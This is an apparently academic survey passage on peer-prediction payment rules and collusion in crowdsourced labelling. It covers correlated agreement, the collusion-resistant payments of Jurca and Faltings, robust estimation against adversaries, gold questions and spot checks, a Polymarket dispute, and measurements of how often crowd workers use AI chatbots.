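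Most recent theory still assumes that strategies are fixed across tasks. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) defines them this way, and *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* states that its definition of truthfulness does not cover arbitrary strategies over the whole list of tasks.

### Patterns that workers can see in the task

Shuffling works only if the task gives workers nothing to coordinate on. Suppose they agree to label a comment "abusive" if it has more than 20 words. Shuffling changes a comment's number but not its length, so their labels still match. If half of the comments are that long, the workers earn 0.50 by counting words.

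*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* gives other examples, such as grading an essay by its length or labelling a picture by the colour of its top-left pixel. Such features are often easier to judge than the real question, and workers agree on them more reliably. The paper shows that workers have no reason to switch if answering the intended question pays more than reporting any such feature could. With two options, this condition is hard to meet. If a share $s$ of tasks has a feature that nobody misses, workers who report the feature earn $2s(1-s)$. With $s=0.1$ this is 0.18, the same as honest work with accuracy 0.8. Any unmistakable feature present in 10% to 90% of tasks would therefore pay at least as well as honest labelling at that accuracy, with less effort.

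The theory excludes these features by assumption. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026), which applies correlated agreement to participants who train a model together, lists the standard condition that participants cannot distinguish tasks before they see their signals. This condition fails if a worker can see a comment's length before reading it.

A platform could subtract agreement only on other comments of similar length. Workers who label by length would then agree on those comments too and earn nothing. But the platform has to guess which feature the workers are using, and they can switch to another. Spot checks against known labels don't require this guess.

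Even without collusion, these rules can underpay honest workers when tasks differ. In *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks*, Mandal, Leifer and colleagues (2016) considered a mapping service that asks users whether a restaurant is noisy, accessible by wheelchair or serves wine. "Yes" may be common for one question and rare for another, so agreement across questions is a poor measure of how often workers agree by chance. In their example with three tasks, correlated agreement pays honest workers an average of −0.08, while a worker who always gives one particular answer earns about 0.15 when paired with an honest peer.

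For each shared task, their version of the rule calculates which pairs of answers are more common on that task than across the other tasks. It is informed truthful under mild conditions, but only if workers use the same strategy for every question. Mandal and colleagues point out that this assumption is harmless when tasks are alike but may not be here. Users can see which question they are answering, so they could agree to say "yes" about noise and "no" about wine.

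### Agents that learn from their pay

Real workers may try different strategies and keep the ones that pay, so researchers have tested the rules on simulated agents that learn this way. In some tests, strategies that pay better than average spread through the population. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* reports that honesty was significantly more stable in such tests when the rule made it the best-paid strategy. Mandal and colleagues report that rules using several tasks avoided uninformative equilibria.

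Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, prove a result for two agents who label a long sequence of tasks as 0 or 1. In each round, an agent can report its honest label, report the opposite, or report a fixed 0 or 1 regardless of its honest label. The agent gains 1 if its label matches the peer's label for the current task and loses 1 if it matches the peer's label for the previous task.

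The strategy of always reporting 1 gains a point when the peer's label changes from 0 to 1 and loses a point when it changes back, so its total stays between −1 and 1. Honest reporting can keep accumulating points if the peer is also honest. As the total for honest reporting grows, both agents choose it more often, which further increases its payoff.

Feng and colleagues prove that two agents eventually settle on both reporting honestly or both reporting the opposite, if each agent chooses based on the total each option would have earned so far. The proof covers versions of several common learning algorithms. It requires the probability of choosing an option to fall quickly enough as that option's total falls behind, a condition they added after a reader found a problem with the original 2022 claim.

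Their simulations are weaker evidence. They ran each algorithm 400 times for 800 rounds, but they also counted runs as successes when both agents settled on a constant answer. The simulated signals also broke an assumption of the proof, because one kind of agreement was no more common than disagreement.

The same paper proves that a weaker and more common assumption about learning does not guarantee honesty. An agent has no regret if, in the long run, no single option would have earned more on average than the agent's actual choices. For any payment rule that uses a fixed number of recent rounds, Feng and colleagues show that two agents can have no regret while following a sequence of labels they agreed in advance. Under the payment above, they can do this by alternating between 1 and 0 in step. They always match each other's current label and never the previous one, so they earn 1.00 in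 every round, compared with 0.18 for honest agents with accuracy 0.8 and balanced labels. Neither would earn more by switching to any of the four options. The convergence result does not cover these agents because it applies only to agents whose choices depend on the total each option would have earned so far.

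## Payment rules for crowds that contain a colluding group

A crowd that coordinates well enough can earn more than honest workers under most of the rules described so far. But some workers will usually answer honestly whatever the others do, because they prefer to or because nobody has invited them to collude. The platform can compare the colluders' answers with theirs, so a payment rule can ensure that a small enough group gains nothing by colluding.

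### Finding payments by linear programming

Jurca and Faltings worked out collusion-resistant payment rules for customer reviews in *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments* (2007) and *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2009). In their example, several customers rate the same plumber. A good plumber satisfies 90% of customers, a bad one satisfies 15%, and 80% of plumbers are good. The plumber's quality corresponds to the true label, and the customers correspond to the workers.

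The platform pays each customer according to their own report and the number of positive reports among the others. With four customers, this gives a table of eight payments. A customer's expected pay is a weighted sum of these payments, so requiring honesty to pay at least $1 more than lying gives a linear inequality. Requirements against collusion take a similar form. Linear programming, a standard way to minimise a cost under such inequalities, then finds the cheapest table that satisfies them.

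If the platform ignores collusion, the cheapest payment table pays customers only when all four reports agree: $1.55 each for positive reports and $3.27 each for negative ones. Honest customers earn $1.15 each on average, but would earn $3.27 each if they all reported "negative".

Jurca and Faltings therefore also require honesty to be the only equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy. The new table pays almost nothing when all four reports agree. It pays $6.29 for a positive report if exactly two of the other three are positive, and $12.37 for a negative report if exactly two of the other three are negative. Honest customers now earn $1.82. This approach needs at least four reports.

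The payments in the table still leave a loophole. If three customers report "negative" and the fourth reports "positive", the three earn $12.37 each and the fourth almost nothing, for an average of $9.28. Jurca and Faltings prove that a crowd whose members can use different strategies always has some equilibrium besides honest reporting. They rely on the badly paid member refusing to join the collusion. This assumption is reasonable for customers who review one plumber, but workers who label hundreds of tasks together could take turns accepting the low payment, as the players in the trick-or-treat experiment could have done.

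### What each kind of group can gain

The possible guarantees depend on who can collude, whether members can use different strategies, and whether they can share their pay:

| Who can collude | Strategies | Shared pay | What the payments can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | The same | No | Honesty is the only equilibrium of this kind |
| Everyone | Different | No | Other equilibria exist, but none leaves everyone at least as well off as honesty |
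| Some | The same | No | Honesty is the only equilibrium (found in simulations, not proved) |
| Some | Different | No | Honesty is each colluder's best choice whatever the other colluders do; impossible if more than half collude |
| Some | Different | Yes | The group earns the most by reporting its observations truthfully as a whole, even with only one honest worker |
| Everyone | Different | Yes | Nothing |

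The results without shared pay also hold only if members agree on their strategies before they see the task. If a worker already knows what everyone else will report, the same report pays best whatever the worker saw. No payment rule can then make honesty strictly better in every case, so none can guarantee this for the three friends who discuss every task.

The limit of one half arises because colluders can disguise one member's experience. Suppose a member is satisfied with the plumber, and the other colluders submit the mix of reports that honest customers would typically give if that member had been dissatisfied. If the member is dissatisfied, they do the reverse. Either way, the other reports combine a set typical of a good experience with a set typical of a bad one. The number of positive reports therefore has the same distribution in both cases, so no payment based on it can pay more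 for "positive" when the member is satisfied and more for "negative" when the member is dissatisfied. This strategy requires at least as many other colluders as honest customers, so the colluders, including the member, must make up more than half of the crowd.

Up to that limit, protection can be cheap. With four customers, two of whom may collude, honest customers earn $1.25 on average under the cheapest suitable table, ten cents more than under the table with no protection. Jurca and Faltings also solved 5,000 randomly generated problems. Protection cost almost nothing while less than a third of the crowd colluded, but the cost grew exponentially beyond a third, so they conclude that the practical limit is about a third.

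### One person with several accounts

A person with several Sybil accounts cares only about their total pay, so they can accept a loss on one account to earn more on another. Surprisingly, payments can withstand a larger colluding group in this case. Individual reports may be false, as long as the accounts together submit the correct number of positive reports.

If one person controls every account except one honest customer's, the platform can treat that person's reports as a single prediction. The number of positive reports implies a probability that the honest customer was satisfied, and a proper scoring rule pays the person according to the accuracy of this prediction. The person earns the most by submitting the true number of positive reports. These payments can be very expensive, and their cost grows exponentially once the person's accounts make up more than half of the crowd.

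The model assumes that every account has had its own experience with the plumber, but in labelling, a worker with five accounts may look at a photograph only once. The scoring rule still works fairly well in this case. Someone who had one good experience and controls five of six accounts should expect the honest customer to be satisfied with probability 0.87. Three positive reports out of five imply a probability of 0.84, and four imply 0.90. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, reporting three positives and two negatives pays best, so copying the same answer five times would earn the person less.

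A payment table designed for one kind of group may not stop another. Under the $1.25 table, a person who controls two of the four accounts, one with a good experience and one with a bad one, earns about a cent more by reporting two negatives. Jurca and Faltings also warn that payments designed for a certain number of colluders may fail against fewer, though they doubt that this matters in practice. The platform must also know the probabilities in advance, and the results cover only questions with two possible answers and strategies without randomness.

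### Paying according to a robust estimate

Some groups want to damage the result and do not care what they are paid. Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang (2021), in *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds*, assume that a share $\alpha$ of workers are such adversaries, who can see each other's labels and submit anything. The remaining workers want to earn as much as possible, and the goal is to keep them honest whatever the adversaries do.

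The payment is based on how strongly the answers of two workers, $a$ and $b$, depend on each other across many tasks:

$$I = \tfrac12\sum_{k,l}\bigl|P(x_a=k,\,x_b=l)-P(x_a=k)\,P(x_b=l)\bigr|.$$

The value of $I$ is zero if the answers are unrelated. With two equally common options and accuracy 0.8, it is 0.18, the same as the average payment under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. A worker who applies one dishonest strategy to every task cannot raise $I$.

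The platform has to estimate $I$ from reports that include the adversaries' answers. Let $I$ now stand for its true value between honest workers. Suppose the estimation method guarantees that workers earn at least $I-\varepsilon_1$ on average if they are all honest, and at most $I+\varepsilon_2$ whatever strategies they use. The most a worker can gain from dishonesty is then

$$(I+\varepsilon_2)-(I-\varepsilon_1)=\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2.$$

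If workers ignore the tasks, their answers have no true dependence, so they earn at most $\varepsilon_2$. Honest workers earn more than this as long as $I > \varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$. A better estimate therefore strengthens the incentive to be honest.

The simplest method picks a random peer and measures the dependence directly. Schoenebeck and colleagues show that, with many workers and tasks, the gain from dishonesty is at most about $4\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the crowd who are adversaries. For workers who would earn 0.18 by being honest, this bound is useful only if fewer than 4.5% of the crowd are adversaries. Adding tasks does not help, because the platform picks an adversary as the peer just as often.

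A better method uses the fact that each adversary controls only their own answers. For each worker, the platform makes one batch of answer pairs for each possible peer, with different tasks in each batch. Batches from honest peers all follow the same distribution, and a robust learning algorithm by Qiao and Valiant can estimate this distribution even if some batches are false. The error is proportional to $\alpha/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of tasks per batch, so the possible gain from dishonesty approaches zero as the number of tasks grows.

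The proof requires $\alpha$ to be at most 1/900, which is far too strict for most platforms. This limit comes from the learning algorithm, so a better algorithm would raise it. The method also assumes that every worker labels every task, that all pairs of honest workers have the same pattern of agreement, and that all workers who respond to pay use the same strategy.

Schoenebeck and colleagues also give a version for the Dawid-Skene model. It estimates the workers' shared confusion matrix from one group's answers and uses it to infer true labels from a second group's answers. It then pays a third group according to how strongly their answers depend on those labels. The groups rotate so that everyone can be paid, and no worker's own answers affect the labels used to pay them.

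The ten-worker example shows why the inferred labels have to be robust. Under this measure, if the platform knew the true labels, it would pay each honest worker 0.20 and each colluder nothing. If it instead used the labels that EM infers from all ten workers, which follow the colluders' coin, it would pay each colluder 0.50 and each honest worker nothing.

### When honest peers outweigh adversaries

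Liu and Wei (2020), in *Incentives for Federated Learning*, prove a much less strict limit for a related problem. In federated learning, participants train models on their own data and share the models without sharing the data. Liu and Wei pay participants by using correlated agreement to compare their models' predictions with those of a randomly chosen participant's model. For two labels, honesty still pays best with an adversarial share $g$ if

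$$\frac{1-g}{g} > \frac{1-a^*-b^*}{1-a-b}.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are an honest model's error rates on the two true labels, and $a^*$ and $b^*$ are those of the best possible model. $1-a-b$ is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for guessing, and an honest peer rewards honesty in proportion to it. In the worst case, an adversary uses the best possible model and always reports the opposite, which penalises honesty in proportion to $1-a^*-b^*$.

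If honest models are as good as the best possible one, the condition becomes $g<1/2$. If they have accuracy $p$ on both labels and the best possible model is perfect, it becomes $g<1-1/(2p)$. Guo and Kong found the same threshold for combining experts' answers. In both problems, adversaries who know the truth can cancel out honest answers that are only partly accurate.

Liu and Wei tested the payments on two sets of images with an adversarial share of 30%. Participants who randomly changed more of their model's predictions generally earned less, but the scores fluctuated more on the harder set. They did not test participants who coordinate their changes to raise their pay.

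### Protecting the labels and protecting the budget

Colluders may want to change the labels, which requires weight in truth inference, or to earn money, which requires a payment rule that rewards their answers. A defence against one may not prevent the other. In the ten-worker example, Kleindessner and Awasthi's method finds that the colluders are guessing, so a platform that weights workers by skill gives their votes no weight. But if the platform pays by the rule of Dasgupta and Ghosh, the colluders still earn about twice as much as the honest workers. Similarly, the guarantee of Schoenebeck and colleagues keeps other workers honest but does not limit what adversaries earn.

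A good payment rule can also fail to protect the labels. Suppose colluders with accuracy 0.8 label 980 of 1,000 tasks honestly and reverse their answers on the other 20. Under the rule of Dasgupta and Ghosh, this lowers their average pay from comparisons with honest peers by only 4%. If changing those 20 labels is worth more to them than the lost pay, the rule will not stop them. To offset such outside benefits, Jurca and Faltings let the platform increase the margin by which honesty must pay more than lying, but this raises everyone's pay.

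### The March 2025 vote on Polymarket

A dispute on Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, centred on outside benefits. Anyone can challenge a proposed outcome, and holders of a digital token called UMA then vote on the dispute. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that only about 1.5% of proposals are disputed. Voters vote secretly and reveal their votes later, and those who vote incorrectly lose some of their tokens.

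In March 2025, about $7 million was at stake on Polymarket over whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal proposed by US president Donald Trump. According to Web3 Is Going Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, the market resolved to "yes" although the two sides had reached no agreement, and a large token holder had cast many of the "yes" votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the outcome went against its users' expectations but refused refunds. ForkLog relays a claim, from a social media post citing a Discord message, that the holder used three accounts to cast five million votes, 25% of the total, and profited from the result. This is weaker evidence than Polymarket's own acknowledgement.

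As in peer prediction, the vote has no answer key, and a voter's reward depends on how other people vote. If everyone expects "yes" to win, voting "yes" is the safe choice even for someone who believes the answer is "no". *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, cites this market as a case where voters may have been afraid to oppose a large holder. Secret voting makes it harder for a large holder to influence other voters, but the holder can still announce how they will vote.

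The resemblance is limited, however, because the vote settles one question at a time, so the platform cannot compare answers across tasks. The evidence is also mostly public, whereas peer prediction tries to learn what each worker saw privately. Votes count in proportion to tokens held, so splitting tokens between accounts gains no extra votes, but one rich person can have as much weight as thousands of others. *SoK* reports that the five largest accounts controlled 45.6% of votes and the largest 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to pass a decision. These accounts could have even fewer owners, because *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) notes that different accounts may belong to the same person.

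A token holder can also bet on the question being decided. If the holder's side wins the vote, the profit on the bet can be much larger than any penalty for voting incorrectly. The thresholds of Jurca and Faltings do not apply to such a holder unless the margin for honesty exceeds that profit.

This one case does not show that the votes are usually wrong. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) gave language models the rules of 259 disputed markets and let them search for information available before each vote. The best model's answer matched the final outcome in 89.6% of cases. Some of the remaining disputes may have been ambiguous, such as the one over a market with more than $200 million in bets on whether Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit. Traders complained about the "no" outcome, but UMA's co-founder rejected claims of manipulation.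 According to *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a newer version of the UMA contract can restrict who may propose an outcome, but token holders still decide disputes.

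## What a small number of checked answers adds

One checked answer can settle the earlier case of ten workers in two matching groups, where five were honest and five imitated them around a false list of answers. Labels alone were not enough. Suppose everyone in one group labels a task A, everyone in the other labels it B, and an expert finds that the true label is A. The first group is then more than 500 times as likely as the second to be the honest one. Even with one dissenter in each group, the odds would be about 33 to 1.

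The check breaks the tie because the expert's answer does not come from the crowd. In an even simpler case from *A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017), the workers' answers fit only two solutions, one the exact opposite of the other, and a single verified answer is enough to choose between them.

### Finding the honest cluster

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) prove in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* that a few checks can even make up for the lack of an honest majority. In their model, workers rate items from 0 to 1, and a manager wants to find the best fraction $\beta$ of the items. A fraction $\alpha$ of the workers are reliable, meaning they err independently and agree with the manager on average. The others may collude and submit any ratings.

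Reliable workers roughly agree on which items are best, so they form a cluster that contains a fraction $\alpha$ of the crowd. Colluders can form equally large clusters, for example by shuffling the reliable workers' ratings among the items, but the crowd has room for at most $1/\alpha$ separate clusters of this size. If 30% of workers are reliable, there are at most three. After the workers have finished, the manager rates a few random items and picks the cluster that agrees best with those ratings. Colluders therefore cannot adapt their answers to the checks.

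Finding the clusters is harder, because in a large dataset two workers seldom rate the same items. Imagine a complete table with a row for each worker and a column for each item, with a 1 wherever the item is among that worker's favourites and a 0 elsewhere. The reliable workers' rows would all be the same, so that part of the table would have rank one. The algorithm looks for a table $M$ that fits the available ratings $A$ and has a similarly simple structure. For $n$ workers, $m$ items and a permitted error $\varepsilon$, it solves

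$$\max_M \sum_{i,j}A_{ij}M_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le M_{ij}\le 1,\quad \sum_j M_{ij}\le \beta m,\quad \|M\|_*\le \frac{2}{\alpha\varepsilon}\sqrt{\alpha\beta nm}.$$

Missing ratings count as zero. The last condition limits the nuclear norm, the sum of the table's singular values, which is easier to optimise than the rank it replaces. This limit forces rows to share patterns, so the algorithm can use the whole crowd's ratings to fill the gaps in one worker's row. It must still allow $1/\alpha$ clusters, because colluders could create that many. The limit on each row's total prevents a spammer from gaining influence by giving top ratings to half of the items when honest workers give them to only a few.

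The algorithm then scores each row by how well it matches the manager's ratings, averages the best-scoring fraction $\alpha$ of rows, and selects items based on that average.

### The cost in ratings

Steinhardt and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability, the selected items are on average at most $\varepsilon$ worse than the best possible selection. If there are as many workers as items, the required numbers of ratings per worker, $k$, and checks by the manager, $k_0$, are of the order of

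$$k \sim \frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3\varepsilon^4},\qquad k_0 \sim \frac{\log(1/\alpha\beta\varepsilon)}{\beta\varepsilon^2}.$$

Neither number grows with the size of the dataset. The table shows what the formulas give without constants and logarithms.

| Reliable workers | Items sought | Permitted error | Checks by the manager | Ratings per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Best 20% | 0.1 | 500 | 1.9 million |
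| 60% | Best 20% | 0.1 | 500 | 230,000 |
| 30% | Best 20% | 0.2 | 125 | 120,000 |
| 30% | Best 50% | 0.2 | 50 | 46,000 |

A manager could probably make 500 checks, but no worker could give 1.9 million ratings, which is more than the number of tasks on the commercial platform described earlier. That platform also had about 400 tasks for every worker, and the number of ratings each worker must give grows in proportion to the ratio of tasks to workers.

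Mistakes by honest workers further increase the number of checks and ratings needed. If items are either good or bad and honest workers are right 70% of the time, the guaranteed error is 3.5 times as large. Getting it back down to 0.1 would take about 12 times as many checks and 150 times as many ratings.

The proof requires these numbers, but the algorithm might work with fewer. Steinhardt and colleagues call their bound on ratings per worker "likely not optimal" and hope for one that would give about 600 ratings in the first row of the table. There is much less room to reduce the number of checks, which they show is already close to the minimum when $\alpha\le\beta$.

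### Other ways to use a few checks

Meister and Valiant get by with very little work from each worker, but they need an enormous crowd. Each worker labels $r$ random tasks with two options, and honest workers err independently with probability $p$. A small number of verified answers is then enough to infer nearly all the labels if the honest share satisfies

$$\alpha > \frac{1}{(2-2p)^r}.$$

Under this condition, the correct pattern of answers to any $r$ tasks is more common than it would be if everyone guessed. The platform can therefore rule out at least one pattern for every set of $r$ tasks, which leaves only a few broadly different solutions to check. If honest workers never err and each labels ten tasks, the condition can hold even when they make up as little as 0.1% of the crowd. At or below the threshold, colluders can make every pattern equally common, so the labels contain no information.

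However, the number of workers has to grow roughly as the number of tasks to the power $r$, where $r$ is the number of tasks each worker labels. For 1,000 tasks, about a million workers are needed if each labels two tasks, and about $10^{30}$ if each labels ten.

A platform can also remove workers whom a check proves wrong. Suppose 30% of a large crowd are honest and never err, and the other 70% collude. If more than 70% of workers give a task the same label, that label must be correct, because the colluders alone are too few to produce that majority. Otherwise, the platform buys a check and removes everyone who was wrong. For example, if half of the colluders give the wrong label, the correct label gets only 65% of the votes. The check removes those colluders, and the honest share rises from 30% to 46%. Colluders therefore either let the correct label win by a large margin or risk losing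 their accounts.

*Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2017) uses checks in this way to train a classifier, a program that labels new items. The method needs at most $2/\alpha$ checks in total, and only one if about 40% of the workers are perfect.

*Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2021) allows honest workers to make mistakes, because perfect workers are rare. Each check then removes some honest workers too, so the honest share grows only if honest workers make few enough mistakes. The proof requires their error rate to be below $\alpha/16$, which is 1.9% when 30% of the crowd is honest ($\alpha = 0.3$). The seven honest workers in the earlier example, where three colluders share a coin flip, are each wrong on 30% of tasks, far above this limit. The method also needs about 100 labels per task for a batch of 1,000 tasks, compared with six on the commercial platform.

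### Gold questions and their cost

Platforms mostly use known answers to grade individual workers, by mixing gold questions in with the ordinary tasks. This takes more checking than choosing between two clusters, because the platform has to judge each worker separately.

Suppose each question has two options and a worker must answer seven of ten gold questions correctly to pass. A worker who guesses passes 17% of the time, and an honest worker with accuracy 0.7 fails 35% of the time. With 50 gold questions and a pass mark of 31, these figures fall to about 6% and 8%.

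If each of the 2,413 workers on the commercial platform answered 50 gold questions, the platform would pay for about 120,000 labels for tasks whose answers it already knew, which is only 2% of the six million labels it bought. Experts would have to label only 50 tasks if every worker got the same questions, and about 120,000 if every worker got different ones. Reusing questions is far cheaper, but colluding workers may come to recognise them.

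Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend a few tens to a hundred gold questions for people who compare the answers of language models. They study a company that pays a bonus to workers who pass. If workers' effort were fixed, extra questions would very quickly remove the element of luck. But workers who know they will almost certainly pass can put in less effort, until they are only just good enough. Luck then continues to matter, and the variance of the result shrinks only in proportion to

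$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\log n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of gold questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 2.4.

Liu and colleagues also recommend questions that look like ordinary tasks and have a clear answer. To find them cheaply, they use a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. On most of the six datasets, more than 90% of the model's most confident predictions matched the human choice. Human experts could then remove any remaining doubtful questions.

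In a trial with 90 people, Liu and colleagues compared realistic gold questions with obvious attention checks, such as "Please select the first option". People who got all the gold questions right were more accurate on the other tasks than people who missed at least one, and this gap was larger than for the attention checks. The result suggests that realistic gold questions are better at identifying careful workers, but the trial did not include colluding groups.

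Gold questions are poor at catching colluders who are usually right. The group described earlier reverses its answers on only 20 of 1,000 tasks. On average, one of 50 random gold questions would be among those 20, while an honest worker with accuracy 0.8 would get ten of the 50 wrong. Workers who copy an accurate colleague also pass. Some tasks have no single right answer, such as translating a paragraph or drawing an interesting picture, two examples given by Steinhardt and colleagues.

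### Why checks work better without peer payments

A platform that pays workers by comparing their answers can also check some answers to discourage coordination. Workers can earn more by agreeing on an easy feature than by doing the task, as in the earlier example of labelling comments by length. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this problem affects every payment rule that uses only workers' reports and requires no advance knowledge of how the answers are distributed.

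Such a rule cannot detect which feature of the task workers are reporting. Suppose it pays more for reports with the statistical pattern of honest abuse labels than for reports with the pattern of comment length. On another set of tasks, the feature the platform wants might have the second pattern and an irrelevant feature the first. The rule would then pay workers more for reporting the irrelevant feature. Even if both features had the same pattern, workers would prefer to report the one that takes less effort.

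An expert's label breaks this symmetry. Suppose the platform checks a random share $p$ of tasks, pays for those using Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule with an expert in place of the peer, and pays a fixed amount for the rest. If both labels are equally common, a worker with accuracy 0.8 earns an average of $0.30 per checked task, while one who reports an irrelevant feature earns an average of zero. Careful work that costs the worker three cents per task is then worthwhile once the platform checks more than 10% of tasks.

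One might expect the platform to need fewer checks if it also used peer prediction on the unchecked tasks. In this example, it needs far more. Honest workers earn $0.18 per unchecked task, but workers who all report a feature present in half of the tasks earn $0.50. For honesty to pay at least as well, the platform needs

$$0.30p+0.18(1-p)-0.03 \;\ge\; 0.50(1-p),$$

so it has to check at least 56% of tasks.

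Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that adding peer prediction never reduces the number of checks needed if, without checks, workers would earn more by reporting the shared feature than by working honestly, even when honest work takes no effort. They show that this condition holds for all the rules they know of that need no advance knowledge, provided that workers can observe a suitable feature perfectly and without effort. Checks alone also give a stronger guarantee. Because no worker's pay depends on the others' answers, honesty is each worker's best choice whatever the others do.

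This guarantee does not cover copying. If one of the three friends studies a task and the other two submit the same answer, all three do equally well on the checks, two of them without doing the work. The labels are still informative, but the platform has paid three workers for one independent opinion.

### When peer payments still help

*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that the comparison is unfair to peer prediction because it keeps the payment for a checked answer fixed. In the example above, paying ten times as much for each checked answer would cut the share of answers that need checking from 10% to 1%. The comparison also adds up payments task by task, whereas a platform can often motivate workers more cheaply by ranking them and paying the top ones more. It also assumes that workers who make no effort all see exactly the same thing.

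Without these assumptions, peer prediction looks much better. Xu and colleagues simulated 50 workers who each labelled 50 tasks, with five labels per task, and paid them by rank. They worked out what share of tasks a platform would have to check to motivate workers as cheaply as peer prediction does. When the aim was a moderately high level of effort, correlated agreement was equivalent to checking slightly less than half of the tasks, and a flat payment for agreement was equivalent to checking more than 60%. When workers made little effort, peer prediction was equivalent to checking a much smaller share, because their peers' answers were too noisy.

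The simulations measured only how well payments motivate effort. The simulated workers always reported honestly what they saw and had no easily judged feature to coordinate on. This is why a flat payment for agreement could do so well, even though it pays a crowd the most for always giving the same answer. Xu and colleagues accept that such features may still be a very strong objection to peer prediction. People who rate a language model's answers, for example, can judge how authoritative an answer sounds more easily than whether it is true.

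### Learning when to buy a check

A platform can choose when to check answers instead of checking a fixed share of tasks. Dong, Li and Wang (2021), in *Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd*, use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to decide how much to pay each worker and when to buy a check. The program normally has only EM's estimates of the workers' accuracy, which can be 100% if all the workers coordinate. A check reveals their true accuracy but adds a percentage to the total payment for that round.

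The program buys a check when it would otherwise pay more than a certain share of workers the lowest amount, which the researchers treat as a sign of uncertainty. Collusion is rare in their simulations and the program has few chances to learn from it, so they train it more often on rounds where the estimated accuracies changed suddenly.

The tests used four datasets of real labels with simulated strategic workers. On a set of film reviews with collusion, the program did about as well as a version with a check in every round. It could cope with collusion that occurred at most once every 150 rounds, but did worse when collusion was more frequent.

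Real colluders might be harder to deal with than the simulated ones, which acted on a fixed schedule. A group that started colluding gradually would cause no sudden change for the program to learn from. The checks were also cheap, at 5% to 40% of the round's payments. On a platform that buys six labels per task, 20% of the payments would buy 1.2 ordinary labels per task, which would rarely be enough to pay an expert to check every task.

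## Workers who consult the same AI model

Two workers who paste the same comment into the same language model will often submit the same label, and when the model is wrong, they make the same mistake. This looks like copying in the platform's table of labels, even though the workers haven't coordinated and may never learn of each other.

### What carries over from collusion

EM can overrate a block of workers who use the same AI model, just as it overrates a block of colluders, and payments can favour the block too. If three workers in the ten-worker example always submit one model's answers, which are right 80% of the time, Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment rule gives each of them 0.20 per task and each honest worker 0.09.

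Motive is less informative when workers consult the same AI model, because they may be trying to answer well and nobody chooses which tasks the model gets wrong. Defences against contact between workers also become less effective. Hiding other people's answers and shuffling the tasks makes coordination harder for colluders, but a model can give the same answer to workers who have never been in contact, whatever order the tasks appear in. AI use can also spread to more than half of the crowd without anyone recruiting them, which would undermine methods that rely on an honest majority.

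The workers who use the model can also vary from task to task. Suppose each of ten workers uses it on a random 30% of tasks. On average, three labels per task still come from the model. But any two workers both use it on only 9% of tasks, and every pair looks alike, so a detector cannot find a distinct group. EM also has no block of workers to overrate, and it behaves much like a majority vote because all the workers are about equally accurate.

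### How many workers use AI

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct measurement so far of AI use in submissions. The researchers studied 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly and worked on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants. The workers donated their chat histories, which the researchers matched by time to 712,930 submissions. They then used a language model to classify whether each overlapping chat had supplied part of an answer.

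About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for at least one submission, but it contributed to only 1% of submissions. That share did not rise detectably between December 2022 and February 2026. 5% of the workers made 64% of the assisted submissions. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers, whereas Prolific's AI detector checks only open-ended answers.

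The 1% figure may be too low, because three-quarters of these workers also used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers did not have. It may be too high for Prolific as a whole, because the sample included only regular ChatGPT users.

Surveys and typing records give higher figures, partly because they count people instead of submissions. Sehgal and colleagues asked another 2,500 Prolific workers in July 2026, and 11% said they had used AI on a study at some point. A method that hides individual answers gave an estimate of 14%. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), 6% of about 1,200 Prolific workers said they used AI to write responses or pick multiple-choice answers. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025. About 9% submitted text they could not have typed themselves, which suggests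 AI or other outside help.

Measured rates of AI use depend far more on the platform than on the method of measurement. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms in July and August 2025, recording what people copied and pasted and asking whether they had used AI. They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk for AI use. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been coordinating or using several accounts.

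Of those flagged, 67% answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of everyone else, although all the models that Xu and Malkin tried got it right. Perhaps those flagged used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest without it. If so, the 84% overstates how many would use AI to choose labels.

Fully automated respondents seem to be rarer. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and identified 11% to 16% of those on Mechanical Turk as agents, compared with at most 1% on the other platforms. Most of these agents resembled older bots more than language models. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* notes that Prolific built the detection tool and funded the study, so the company had an interest in the result.

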